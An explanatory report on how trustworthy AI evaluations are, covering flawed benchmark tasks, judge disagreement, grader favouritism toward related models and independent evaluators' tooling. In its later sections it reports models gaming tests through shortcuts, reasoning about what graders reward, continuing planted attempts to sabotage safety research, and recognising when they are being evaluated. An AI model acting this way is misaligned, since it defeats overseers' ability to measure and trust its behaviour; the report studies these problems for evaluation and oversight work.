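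The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the task had never specified. In one case, the tests tried to import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, and later withdrew the recommendation. In the audit behind OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the entire set that found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. That range excludes tasks with tests so loose that incomplete fixes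 pass, which OpenAI also counted.

OpenAI traces many of these faults to where the tasks came from. Programmers wrote the bug reports and tests for their colleagues, often after long discussions, so someone who sees only the final text may lack information that those programmers and their colleagues had.

Mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems specifically to test AI models, and other experts reviewed them. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, announced the benchmark for the research organisation Epoch AI and reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records errors in 42% of problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed in June. The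 early and late figures come from different versions of the benchmark and different kinds of review, but the human reviewers clearly missed many errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models on the corrected set, while their ranking stayed similar.

These audits show that expert authorship alone doesn't justify calling a task set "gold". They also support using models to check people's work, though a model will probably accept a wrong answer key if it makes the same mistake itself. None of the audits compared human-written tasks with AI-written ones, so they don't show that AI-written tasks would be better.

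The audits may also find one kind of error more easily than another. OpenAI chose the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it audited because o3 often failed them, so the audit was good at finding tests that were too strict but poor at finding ones that were too loose. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers most often named loose tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. A laboratory that leaves models to check its gold set could therefore miss tests that accept bad work.

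### Disagreement among the judges

People also disagree with each other where correctness is a matter of judgement. *TraceDance* (2026), which describes a system for turning records of real AI use into tests, collected two human ratings for each of 84 responses. The raters agreed 81% of the time, but a rater who failed every response would have matched a human rating 83.3% of the time, because people passed only 16.7% of the responses. When one person passed a response, the other also passed it only 42.9% of the time. A panel of AI graders did about as well by that measure, since 44.7% of its passes were also human passes.

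Some of this disagreement comes from unclear criteria. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators who had each written their own marking scheme gave the same case scores ranging from 0% to 100%. Agreeing on a scheme first would probably have narrowed that range.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) gives a useful example of how to handle the problem. Two people independently labelled all 120 recorded episodes. They then recalibrated their criteria, judged again whether the agents had complied with policy, and met to settle their differences. The released data include the labels from before they reached consensus, so readers can see how much they disagreed. However, the two worked at the same company and may have shared assumptions that outsiders would have questioned.

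### Whether the work is human

A laboratory that pays for human work may receive model output instead, so a contract for "human labels" is weak evidence about who produced them. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West gave a summarising task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise synthetic text. The study covered only a few dozen workers and a task that models do easily, so it doesn't give a rate for specialist task-writers.

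Experts use models too. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of the mathematics preprints posted on arXiv in August 2026 included an acknowledgment of AI use, up from 4% in April. The mathematicians did nothing improper, but a laboratory that wants problems from people working without a model's influence now has to ask for them explicitly.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a project run by mathematicians to test AI on research problems. The project required problem authors not to discuss candidate problems with an AI system before the announcement, except in a controlled setting where the provider kept no data. Authors also had to confirm that they would do no paid work for AI companies from March to September 2026. These rules depend on the authors' honesty, and their main purpose was to keep the problems secret and avoid conflicts of interest.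 A laboratory could add a rule against using models to write the reference solutions, and enter each author's declaration in the provenance record.

### Leakage, saturation and cost

Even a flawless task set loses value once models have seen the answers. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for at least some tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that models also copied solutions to SWE-bench Pro from the projects' commit histories, and that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its rankings. The best pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, higher than the share of tasks that OpenAI did not flag as broken in either of its reviews. Models must therefore have passed some of the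 broken tasks, whether through loose tests, lucky guesses or prior knowledge.

Holding tasks back reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers means sending the developer the tasks. First Proof's organisers chose not to test their problems on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in advance because OpenAI did not offer that model without data retention.

A task set can also become too easy. No model solved more than 2% of FrontierMath when it launched in November 2024. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on the main set of the corrected version and 88% on its hardest tier. A saturated set can still check a grader, but it gives a less precise estimate of how often the grader lets bad work pass. If a model does 95% of the tasks correctly, 200 gold transcripts contain only about ten failures on which to base that estimate.

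As tasks get harder, fewer people can write or judge them. One response is to use problems whose answers nobody knows yet. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 open mathematical problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. People still have to translate each problem into Lean correctly. Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean. For cases where people can no longer supply trusted answers, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes ranking models by the outcomes of adversarial exchanges between them. That would give up the independent human comparison that a gold set is meant to provide.

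Checking by people takes a lot of work well before that stage. The original screening of SWE-bench took 5,097 reviews, three for each problem, and still left at least 82 flawed problems in the final 500. First Proof recruited 30 expert mathematicians to judge 39 solutions to ten problems, and at least two of them reported on each solution. In the invented example, if a person needs half an hour to judge a transcript, two independent judges would spend 200 hours on the gold set for a single model. A developer could do this for a major release, but probably not every time its models rewrite a grader during a busy week.

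### FrontierMath's owner

A company that pays for a benchmark's problems may own them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the benchmark's problems and owns them. OpenAI had access to their statements and solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI's competitors therefore could not study the problems as OpenAI could.

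Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. Most believed only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch has since acknowledged that it should have been more open and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part.

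According to the discussion in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train models on the material. One commenter urged Epoch to get that in writing. Nothing in Epoch's account suggests that OpenAI broke the agreement. The 50 solutions that Epoch withheld offer a partial check. Epoch chose them at random, so a model trained on the other solutions should do noticeably worse on these 50 problems. But if a model solves 60% of such problems, chance alone could move its score on 50 of them by about 14 points in either direction, so only a large gap would stand out. OpenAI also had the statements of the 50 problems and could in principle have worked out the answers.

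A developer can help fund a task set without owning it. First Proof accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI but ran all the tests itself, including the one of OpenAI's model. It also committed to publishing the problems, solutions and referee reports.

### SecureBio's private tasks

SecureBio, an organisation that tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, has published stricter rules. It says it keeps some tasks as a holdout set that it shares with no outside organisation, and regularly compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the rest. A much better score on the shared tasks would suggest that a developer had trained on them or that they had leaked. SecureBio also inserts canary strings, unique sequences of characters that make leaked text easier to find, and checks whether any tasks have become public.

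SecureBio bars developers from training on any part of its evaluations. For private tasks outside the holdout set, it does not give developers the solutions or scoring information. It reports only summary results, so a developer can't identify individual tasks and optimise for them. It says it follows these practices in every assessment, but it adopted them voluntarily, and its control over developers comes from contracts.

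The rules protect the tasks well, but they would make it harder for a developer to use the set to repair its own harness. An engineer who learns only that two pass rates differ by eight points can't tell which lines of the parser to fix. SecureBio would have to investigate the disagreements itself and describe the fault without revealing the task. Its rules also don't specify whether people or models write the tasks, so a private set is not necessarily human-written.

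### Proposals for permanent sets

Most proposals for lasting human-written sets have had other purposes. After the first audit, OpenAI said it would keep investing in privately authored benchmarks, mainly to limit leakage, and asked industry and academia to do the same. After the second, it called for tests that experienced software developers build specifically to measure what models can do, which would also allow better human oversight of how people make them. It did not ask anyone to keep such a set permanently. SecureBio does keep one, to detect leaks and overfitting. None of these organisations proposed a permanent human-written set as a check on harnesses that AI models write. That use is inferred from their practices and from the statistics of correcting graders, and no rule requires it.

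Someone would have to maintain such a set for years. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note that AI companies have a conflict of interest when they write tests for their own models, but also have much of the necessary expertise. Their memo discusses alternatives, including government institutes, joint work with contractors and grants to third parties, and favours a larger role for public bodies where the risks are serious and private incentives are poor. Public bodies would be well placed to maintain gold tasks on biological or cyber risks, since some of that work requires classified information.

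The tasks could not stay fixed, because they quickly leak and become too easy. First Proof commissions a new batch each time, with a third planned for August to October 2026. A laboratory that wants to compare models over several years could instead replace part of the set each year. It would need to run at least one model on both the old and new tasks to avoid mistaking a change in the tasks for a change in the models.

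## Graders from a different model lineage

People can judge only a few hundred transcripts per model, so automated graders will continue to give most of the verdicts. A laboratory could require those graders to come from a different lineage than the model under test. Nobody appears to have adopted such a rule for AI-written harnesses. Several research groups recommend mixing graders from different model families, but their advice concerns models that score other models' answers, so extending it to harness code is an inference.

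### What the rule would forbid

The rule could be narrow or broad. The table applies four versions of it to M5, the invented model whose predecessor is M4.

| The rule forbids | Example in a test of M5 | What an outsider needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | M5 grades its own transcripts | The grader's exact version |
| The same family | M4 grades M5 | Who developed both models |
| Shared base weights | A start-up's grader, fine-tuned from the base model that M5 also uses | The base model of each |
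| A shared teacher | A rival's grader, trained like M5 on M4's output | The source of each model's synthetic training data |

Outsiders can usually check the first two versions if the laboratory names its grader, and they can often check the third for open-weight models. Checking the fourth requires information that companies rarely publish. For example, the "other models" behind some of the training data for Claude Opus 4.8 are unnamed.

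Models from different companies can share a lineage. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 models that can read images. Two of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo-7B-D, contain Qwen language models. A rule based only on the developer would let one grade the other. DeepSeek's distilled R1 models have two lines of descent, because DeepSeek took base weights from Alibaba or Meta and trained them on the output of its own R1 model.

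These hidden links may affect scores. When the 12 models scored one another's image captions, Koyama and colleagues found that models in some families favored each other's captions. They presume this comes from reused components and overlapping training data, though they did not isolate either cause.

The rule also has to cover any model that wrote the grader. A grader made of ordinary code has no lineage, but a model may have written it, as in the billing example where the hidden tests rounded 12.5 cents the wrong way. Replacing the language models in a harness would not change those tests. The studies below all tested language models acting as graders, so they give no direct evidence about models that write graders.

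### Separating preference from quality

A grader may give its own family high marks because it is biased or because the family did better work. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a study can confuse the two. A grader from each of four open-weight families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, compared every pair of families' answers to 194 prompts. Each grader saw every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. The answers from a grader's own family came from other models in that family, so no grader judged its own answers.

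The obvious test is whether Qwen's grader supports Qwen's answers more than it supports the others. By that test, Qwen's grader looks heavily biased, with a gap of 16 percentage points, and Yi's looks neutral. But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers the same and compared the graders:

same-family lift = support from the family's own grader − average support from the other three graders

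Support is the share of comparisons a family wins, counting half a win when the grader's verdict changes after the answers swap places. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from their own grader and 54.4% from the other graders. Yi's got 49.7% and 42.1%. The lift from a family's own grader was 7.6 points in both cases, so the apparent difference between the two graders came entirely from the quality of the answers. The lift was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, and averaged 6.7.

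This comparison cancels differences between the answers, but it can't show which grader is right. Qwen's grader might be rewarding real strengths that the other three miss. To test this, two people compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing where they came from, and agreed on 266. Adding their verdicts to the statistical model only moved the same-family effect from 0.370 to 0.382 on a log-odds scale. That is evidence against Qwen's grader rewarding real strengths, although people who agree on only two-thirds of the pairs could easily miss small differences in quality.

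Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, put human scores at the centre of the method. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored each answer on qualities such as completeness and factual accuracy. The same nine models then graded the answers. Leaving out a constant for each quality, the regression was:

grader's score = leniency + sensitivity × human score + own-answer bonus + family bonus

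Leniency accounts for graders that give everyone high marks, and sensitivity accounts for differences in how closely graders follow the human scores. The bonuses measure any extra credit a grader gives its own answers or those of related models after these adjustments. The family bonus excludes the grader's own answers, so the method separates self-preference from preference for related models.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers when grading. GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral graders did not, and the smallest Llama model marked its own answers down. The bonuses were small, but most average scores lay between 0.9 and 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o could be as little as 0.02 apart, about the size of the own-answer bonus, so the choice of grader could decide which came first.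 The results were similar when the researchers removed one model family from the comparison and used its graders' scores in place of the human scores.

The models in both studies are now old. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer ones, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked, then ranked all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. The effect ranged from 0.32 positions for one of the Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

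Graders also placed their family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than graders from other families did. That average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so Ansari and colleagues say it cannot separate family preference from self-preference. A rough calculation suggests that both are present. If the average gives equal weight to a model's rankings of its own answer and its sibling's, and models did not favor their siblings, the family figure should be about 0.6, half of 1.22, rather than 1.27. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that graders disagree along family lines but not which graders are right.

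The results in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) are much weaker. The paper used three models to judge feedback on short stories and checked them for favouritism in an appendix. It also compared the win rate each model family got from its own grader with the average it got from the other two. The rate from its own grader was 3.80 points higher for Gemma, 2.63 points higher for Llama and 2.78 points lower for Qwen, all reported without confidence intervals. Gemma's grader also marked Llama's output 5.07 points below the other graders' average, a larger gap than any of the same-family differences. With three graders, it is hard to tell family preference from ordinary differences in how the graders score.

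The two studies used the same generation of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models as graders. The Qwen grader favoured its own family by 7.6 points on general prompts but disfavoured it by 2.8 points on story feedback. A laboratory would therefore have to measure the bias on its own tasks rather than subtract a published figure from its scores.

### Why hiding the name does not help

Most of the preference seems to come from the text itself. In the medical study, revealing the authors' names on 200 questions reduced self-preference only slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each grader and found that text from the grader's own family was about twice as predictable per word fragment as text from other families. When they added predictability to their statistical model, the same-family effect shrank by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity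 causes the preference, since a third factor could make text both easier for a grader to predict and more likely to be rated highly.

All four studies of written answers used open-ended tasks, where a grader's taste may affect the score. Awuni and colleagues note that they did not test code or mathematics, where checkable answers may lead to different results. The evidence of favouritism is therefore most relevant to graders that read a conversation for signs of deception, and least relevant to thirteen hidden tests of a billing program.

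### Mistakes that unrelated models share

A grader with no favourites can still overlook the fault that the tested model overlooked. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. Their measure was:

agreement when both are wrong = questions with the same wrong answer from both ÷ questions that both get wrong

On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on four-option questions, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures were different.

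Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key rather than shared mistakes. If the key is wrong, as it often was in the audits of human-written tasks, two models that both give the correct answer will count as making the same error.

Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the fact that two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right. In simplified form, their measure is:

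similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and pick the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they would be expected to agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

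Goel and colleagues found that graders favour models that resemble them by this measure, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. If that trend has continued, requiring a grader from a different lineage provides less independence with each generation, and the least for the strongest models, which are the most important to test.

### How often two graders miss the same fault

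These measures don't carry over directly to a pass-or-fail grader, because two graders that are both wrong about a transcript have to agree. What matters there is how often both miss a fault. If each misses it with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *r*, then:

P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If two graders each miss an error with probability *p*, the chance that both miss it is the chance of two unrelated misses plus the extra risk from whatever the graders have in common. With *p* at 10%, a correlation of 0.5 between their misses adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5 percentage points.

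Both graders may also depend on the same parser. Suppose it drops the relevant line from 2% of the transcripts that contain a fault. No grader can find the fault in those, whatever its lineage. In the other 98%, the formula applies as before:

| Correlation between graders | Both miss, sound parser | Both miss, faulty shared parser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 11.8% |

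Even with fully independent graders, the shared parser raises the rate of joint misses from 1% to about 3%. A laboratory that already has an unrelated grader would gain more from repairing the parser than from adding another grader.

A laboratory can estimate the correlation between two graders' misses if it has transcripts in which people have already found the faults. Suppose there are 200 such transcripts, each grader misses the faults in 20, and 11 of those 20 are the same for both. Independent graders would share about two misses, while 11 shared misses correspond to a correlation of 0.5. The estimate is rough with so few shared misses, but it is better than assuming the graders are independent because different companies made them. None of the studies above measured this correlation for the faults that a harness has to catch.

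### The judges in the Claude Opus 4.8 audit

Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 is an example of same-family grading. Its automated audit ran about 2,600 sessions, in which an investigator model probed Opus 4.8 and a second model scored the result. The investigators were Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Claude Opus 4.7 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Anthropic also used the standard Opus 4.7, the immediate predecessor of Opus 4.8, to score how well Opus 4.8 followed the constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave) and to summarise training transcripts so that reviewers could look for worrying behaviour.

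One critic warns that this card's graders may share assumptions, noting that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 came through the same training pipeline and tend to reason in similar ways. The critic recommends repeating the evaluations with more diverse judges.

Anthropic had anticipated part of this, writing in the card that "judgments may inherit that model's biases". It tested whether the grader gave higher scores when told that the work was Claude's, and took the result as evidence that self-preference did not strongly affect the scores. The critic replies that this test detects favouritism triggered by a label but does not examine shared reasoning or shared errors. The medical study supports the critic, because nearly all of the preference it found was present when the names were hidden.

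Anthropic can reply more convincingly that the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs also tested Opus 4.8, so the assessment didn't rest on Claude's judgement alone. It can also point out that its Claude reviewers did find faults. The review that used Opus 4.7's summaries found that, in roughly one training episode in a thousand, Opus 4.8 tried to work out what a grader would reward, even where this differed from what the task was meant to achieve.

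Anthropic could also fairly point out that its graders often give scores, and that Claude models have shown little self-preference when scoring, but a strict grader can give its own work low scores and still prefer it. In the medical study, which used a scale from 0 to 5, Claude Opus 5 scored its own answers only 0.02 points higher than the other graders did, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored its own 0.09 points lower. Yet they ranked their own answers higher, by 0.97 and 0.65 positions respectively. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points below the other graders' average but ranked them 2.22 positions higher.

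Another possible defence is that Anthropic mainly compares one Claude model with the next, so a family bias would cancel out, but this works only if the bias is the same for every model in the family. Opus 4.7 may well treat its own transcripts differently from its successor's, and the comparison between those two models was one of the card's main results.

A grader from a different model lineage would not have solved every problem either. Anthropic examined Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of reasoning about a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which the model never mentioned one. Any grader that reads only the transcript will miss these unmentioned cases, just as any grader will miss a line that the parser has dropped.

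### What a foreign grader costs

The best available grader may be a relative of the tested model, particularly at a company with one of the strongest models. Using a weaker outside model as the only grader could do more harm than good, but a weaker model can still be useful as a second opinion. For graders with different miss rates, the formula becomes:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

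Suppose a laboratory's own grader misses 10% of faults. A second grader from the same family, with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, would leave 5.5% of faults unnoticed by either. An unrelated grader that misses 30% would leave only 3%, provided its misses were independent of the first grader's. A correlation of about 0.2 would cancel this advantage, and the work on shared errors suggests that misses by models from different companies could well be that correlated.

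The weaker grader will probably also raise more false alarms. If 1,900 of 2,000 transcripts are sound and the grader wrongly flags one in ten of those, people have 190 extra transcripts to read. At half an hour each, that takes 95 hours.

A laboratory would also be reluctant to send confidential transcripts to a rival's servers. Transcripts from an unreleased model could reveal to a competitor what it can do, and transcripts from tests of biological or cyber capabilities may contain dangerous instructions. The rival's model might also refuse to read them. With an open-weight grader, the laboratory doesn't have to send transcripts to a rival, because it can run the grader on its own computers, as Awuni and colleagues did with all of theirs. It can also keep using the same version for years, while a commercial model may change or be withdrawn.

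Graders also apply different standards, and some barely apply any. In the crossed study, Gemma's grader chose a different winner in 78.8% of cases when the two answers swapped places. Ordinary inconsistency can't explain this, because a grader that picks its preferred answer with probability *p* reverses itself with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds 50%. Gemma was mostly choosing whichever answer came first. Used alone, it disagreed with a balanced panel of four graders on 58.3% of comparisons, compared with 22.1% for Qwen. A laboratory that chose Gemma to avoid a family bias of a few points would have introduced a far larger error, which it could have found beforehand by showing the grader each pair in both orders.

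### Mixed panels and small outside graders

The usual advice, all of it voluntary, is to use a panel of graders. Ansari and colleagues advise using several measures and graders from different families when evaluating medical systems. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest a diverse panel when human scores are unavailable. Awuni and colleagues recommend that no candidate's family dominate the panel, and that evaluators report how the results change with its membership. In their data, a panel with one grader from a candidate's family produced a different result from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

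Averaging scores across a panel reduces the effect of one grader's preference for its own model family but doesn't remove it. If one grader in four favours its family by 6.7 points, the panel's average still moves by about 1.7. A panel that compares models from four families can include a grader from each, so that their preferences partly offset one another. When a developer tests only its own model, nothing offsets the preference of graders from the same family, so the developer would do better to leave them out of the average or report their scores separately.

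How a panel combines its graders' verdicts can matter as much as which graders are on it. Suppose two Claude graders always miss the same faults, a third grader's misses are unrelated to theirs, and each grader misses 10%. Under majority voting, the panel also misses 10%, and the third grader contributes nothing, because the Claude graders outvote it whenever it catches a fault they missed. If a person reads every transcript that any grader flags, the panel misses only 1%. Majority voting is reasonable for ranking essays, where one unusual grader can distort the result, but a safety test may use a panel specifically to catch faults that only one grader notices.

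A panel may also be only slightly better than a single good grader, despite costing more. Stahl and colleagues compared their graders' verdicts with ratings from five people with writing or editing experience. For overall quality, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.38 for the majority vote of three models and 0.34 to 0.36 for the individual models.

Stahl and colleagues also trained small scoring models on human ratings of 1,920 pieces of feedback. These models reached a correlation of 0.43 for overall quality. On whether the advice would help the writer improve the story, they reached 0.42, while the panel, whose members were many times larger, reached 0.23. A laboratory could train a similar grader on its own human judgements, starting from a base model unrelated to its own models, and run it privately at little cost. However, the grader would be narrow, and people would have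 to label new examples whenever the tasks changed.

A small general-purpose model is a less certain choice. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a vendor's open-source system in which a small local model tests agents that run on much larger models, in areas such as customer support and medical triage. Bousetouane reports that the small model could put those agents under meaningful pressure, and attributes this more to the structure of the whole process than to the model's size. But he adds that subtle cases require calibration against a harness with a large model. In this system, several jurors with different personas score each transcript. If one model plays all of them, their different instructions may produce different opinions, but they share a lineage and can all overlook the same fault.

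## Outside evaluators that build their own tooling

A panel of unrelated graders reads transcripts that the company's own harness produced. If the container ran out of memory or the parser dropped a line, every grader works from the same damaged record. An outside evaluator can avoid these faults only by replacing the components that cause them. Evaluators differ in how much they replace, so "independently tested" can mean anything from reading a company's report to building a new test from scratch.

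### How much the outsider replaces

Suppose an outside evaluator wants to check the invented model M5's score on the billing task and 99 others. The evaluator has five options, each of which relies less on the company's tooling than the one before.

| The outsider | Can catch | Will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the company's results | Weak arguments, missing comparisons, errors visible in the material it receives | Anything that leaves no trace in that material |
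| Reruns the company's harness | Misreported figures, lucky runs, undisclosed settings | Every bug in the harness |
| Changes the company's harness | Faults in the parts it changes | Faults in the parts it keeps |
| Writes its own harness for the same tasks | Faults in the company's environment, parser and grader | Leaked answers, and faults in the tasks themselves |
| Writes its own tasks and harness | Conclusions that depend on the company's tasks | Faults in software that both sides use, and good behaviour that the model shows only in tests |

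The five levels are an inference from how evaluators work. No standard for AI evaluation appears to define them.

Rerunning the company's harness can be falsely reassuring because it repeats any errors in the harness. If the loose parser in the billing example turns a true score of 60% into 75% for the company, the outsider will get about 75% too, and readers will see two organisations in agreement. An outsider who changes the harness does better, but has to guess where the faults are unless the company shares a provenance record showing which parts the tested model wrote.

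An outside evaluator that builds its own harness and tasks gets the most separation from the company, but individual mistakes are harder to find. If M5 scores 75% on the company's tasks and 58% on the evaluator's, the evaluator's tasks may simply be harder. When both harnesses run the same tasks, the two organisations can compare results task by task. An evaluator looking for bugs should therefore keep the company's tasks, while one that doubts the company's overall conclusion about M5 should write new ones.

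### Where existing evaluations fall

In October 2025, METR published a summary of its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. The experiments tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model to make it dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major laboratories could have repeated the experiments, so the company asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. The reviewers worked with OpenAI for several weeks and received records of the test runs, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response to their review. They had more influence than someone who reads a finished report, but they could still have missed a bug in OpenAI's scoring code.

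METR, by contrast, applies its own task suite and scoring method, along with a small set of reusable scaffolds, to every model it compares in its capability evaluations. It uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long people take) that the model can complete at a given success rate. METR still depends on developers for early access. It marks 12 of the 15 model evaluation reports on its list as partnerships, and the other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

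A separate harness can have faults of its own. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tests by exploiting shortcuts in them, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did two kinds of work on Claude Opus 4.8. In one, it worked with Meridian Labs, an evaluation non-profit, to run Petri, an open-source tool that came out of Anthropic's fellowship program. Anthropic describes Petri as similar in style to its internal audit, which also relies on investigator and judge models. The run used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as investigators and averaged the scores of three judges: Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In effect, the evaluators changed an existing harness rather than replacing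 it. Models from companies other than Anthropic contributed two-thirds of each score, but any fault in Petri's basic design would have affected all three judges.

The outside run also began from 346 scenarios, about a quarter as many as the internal audit, and simulated every tool. Opus 4.8 did better than competing models on nearly every measure.

Anthropic no longer maintains Petri. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the transfer on 8 May. Anthropic said it wanted the tool to remain independent of any AI laboratory so that people would regard its results as neutral. Meridian now controls future changes, but the transfer did not remove any faults already in the code.

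AISI also ran its own tests on an early version of Opus 4.8. It had the model act as a research agent inside an AI company and looked for attempts to undermine safety research. The model never started one on its own. When AISI inserted invented earlier steps in which the model had already started an attempt, Opus 4.8 continued it 1% of the time, compared with 7% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI decided what to test, but its code may not be entirely separate from Anthropic's, since Anthropic says that AISI made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models will sabotage AI research.

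AISI found that Opus 4.8, when asked, could reliably tell its evaluations apart from real use, and Anthropic found much the same for the fully simulated sessions in its internal audit. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, two harnesses that share no code can produce the same wrong result. Anthropic is somewhat reassured by an experiment in which it suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test and saw only modest changes in behaviour.

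In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal alignment tests on the other's public models, and they published their findings in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards for the tests. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*, Petri was among the tools used in this collaboration.

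In the exchange, each company tested the other's models with its own tasks and harness. If Claude models had introduced an error into Anthropic's tests, there would be no particular reason to expect it to favour o3. But the companies are rivals, so neither was a disinterested judge, and each knew its own models far better than the other's. Each company's tests also reflected its own view of good behaviour. In one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions and so made few false statements, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and made more errors. The ranking of the two companies' models on that test depends on how the grader scores refusals. The exchange was voluntary, and neither company committed to repeating it for every release.

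### Separate tools in safety engineering

Long before AI models wrote code, engineers had to decide how separate a checker's tools should be from the developer's. IEEE 1012 is a standard for the verification and validation of software and hardware, which means checking that a system meets its specification and serves its purpose. An annex describes three kinds of independence for outside verifiers. Managerial independence lets them decide what to examine and report their findings freely, and financial independence keeps their budget out of the developer's control. Technical independence concerns their people and tools.

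For technical independence, the verifiers must not have worked on the system, and they should form their own understanding of the problem. They should also use or develop test and analysis tools separate from the developer's. The annex allows them to share some tools, such as compilers, or simulations that would cost too much to build twice. The verifiers should run qualification tests on shared tools to make sure they contain no errors that could hide errors in the system. Off-the-shelf tools with a long record of use don't need these tests.

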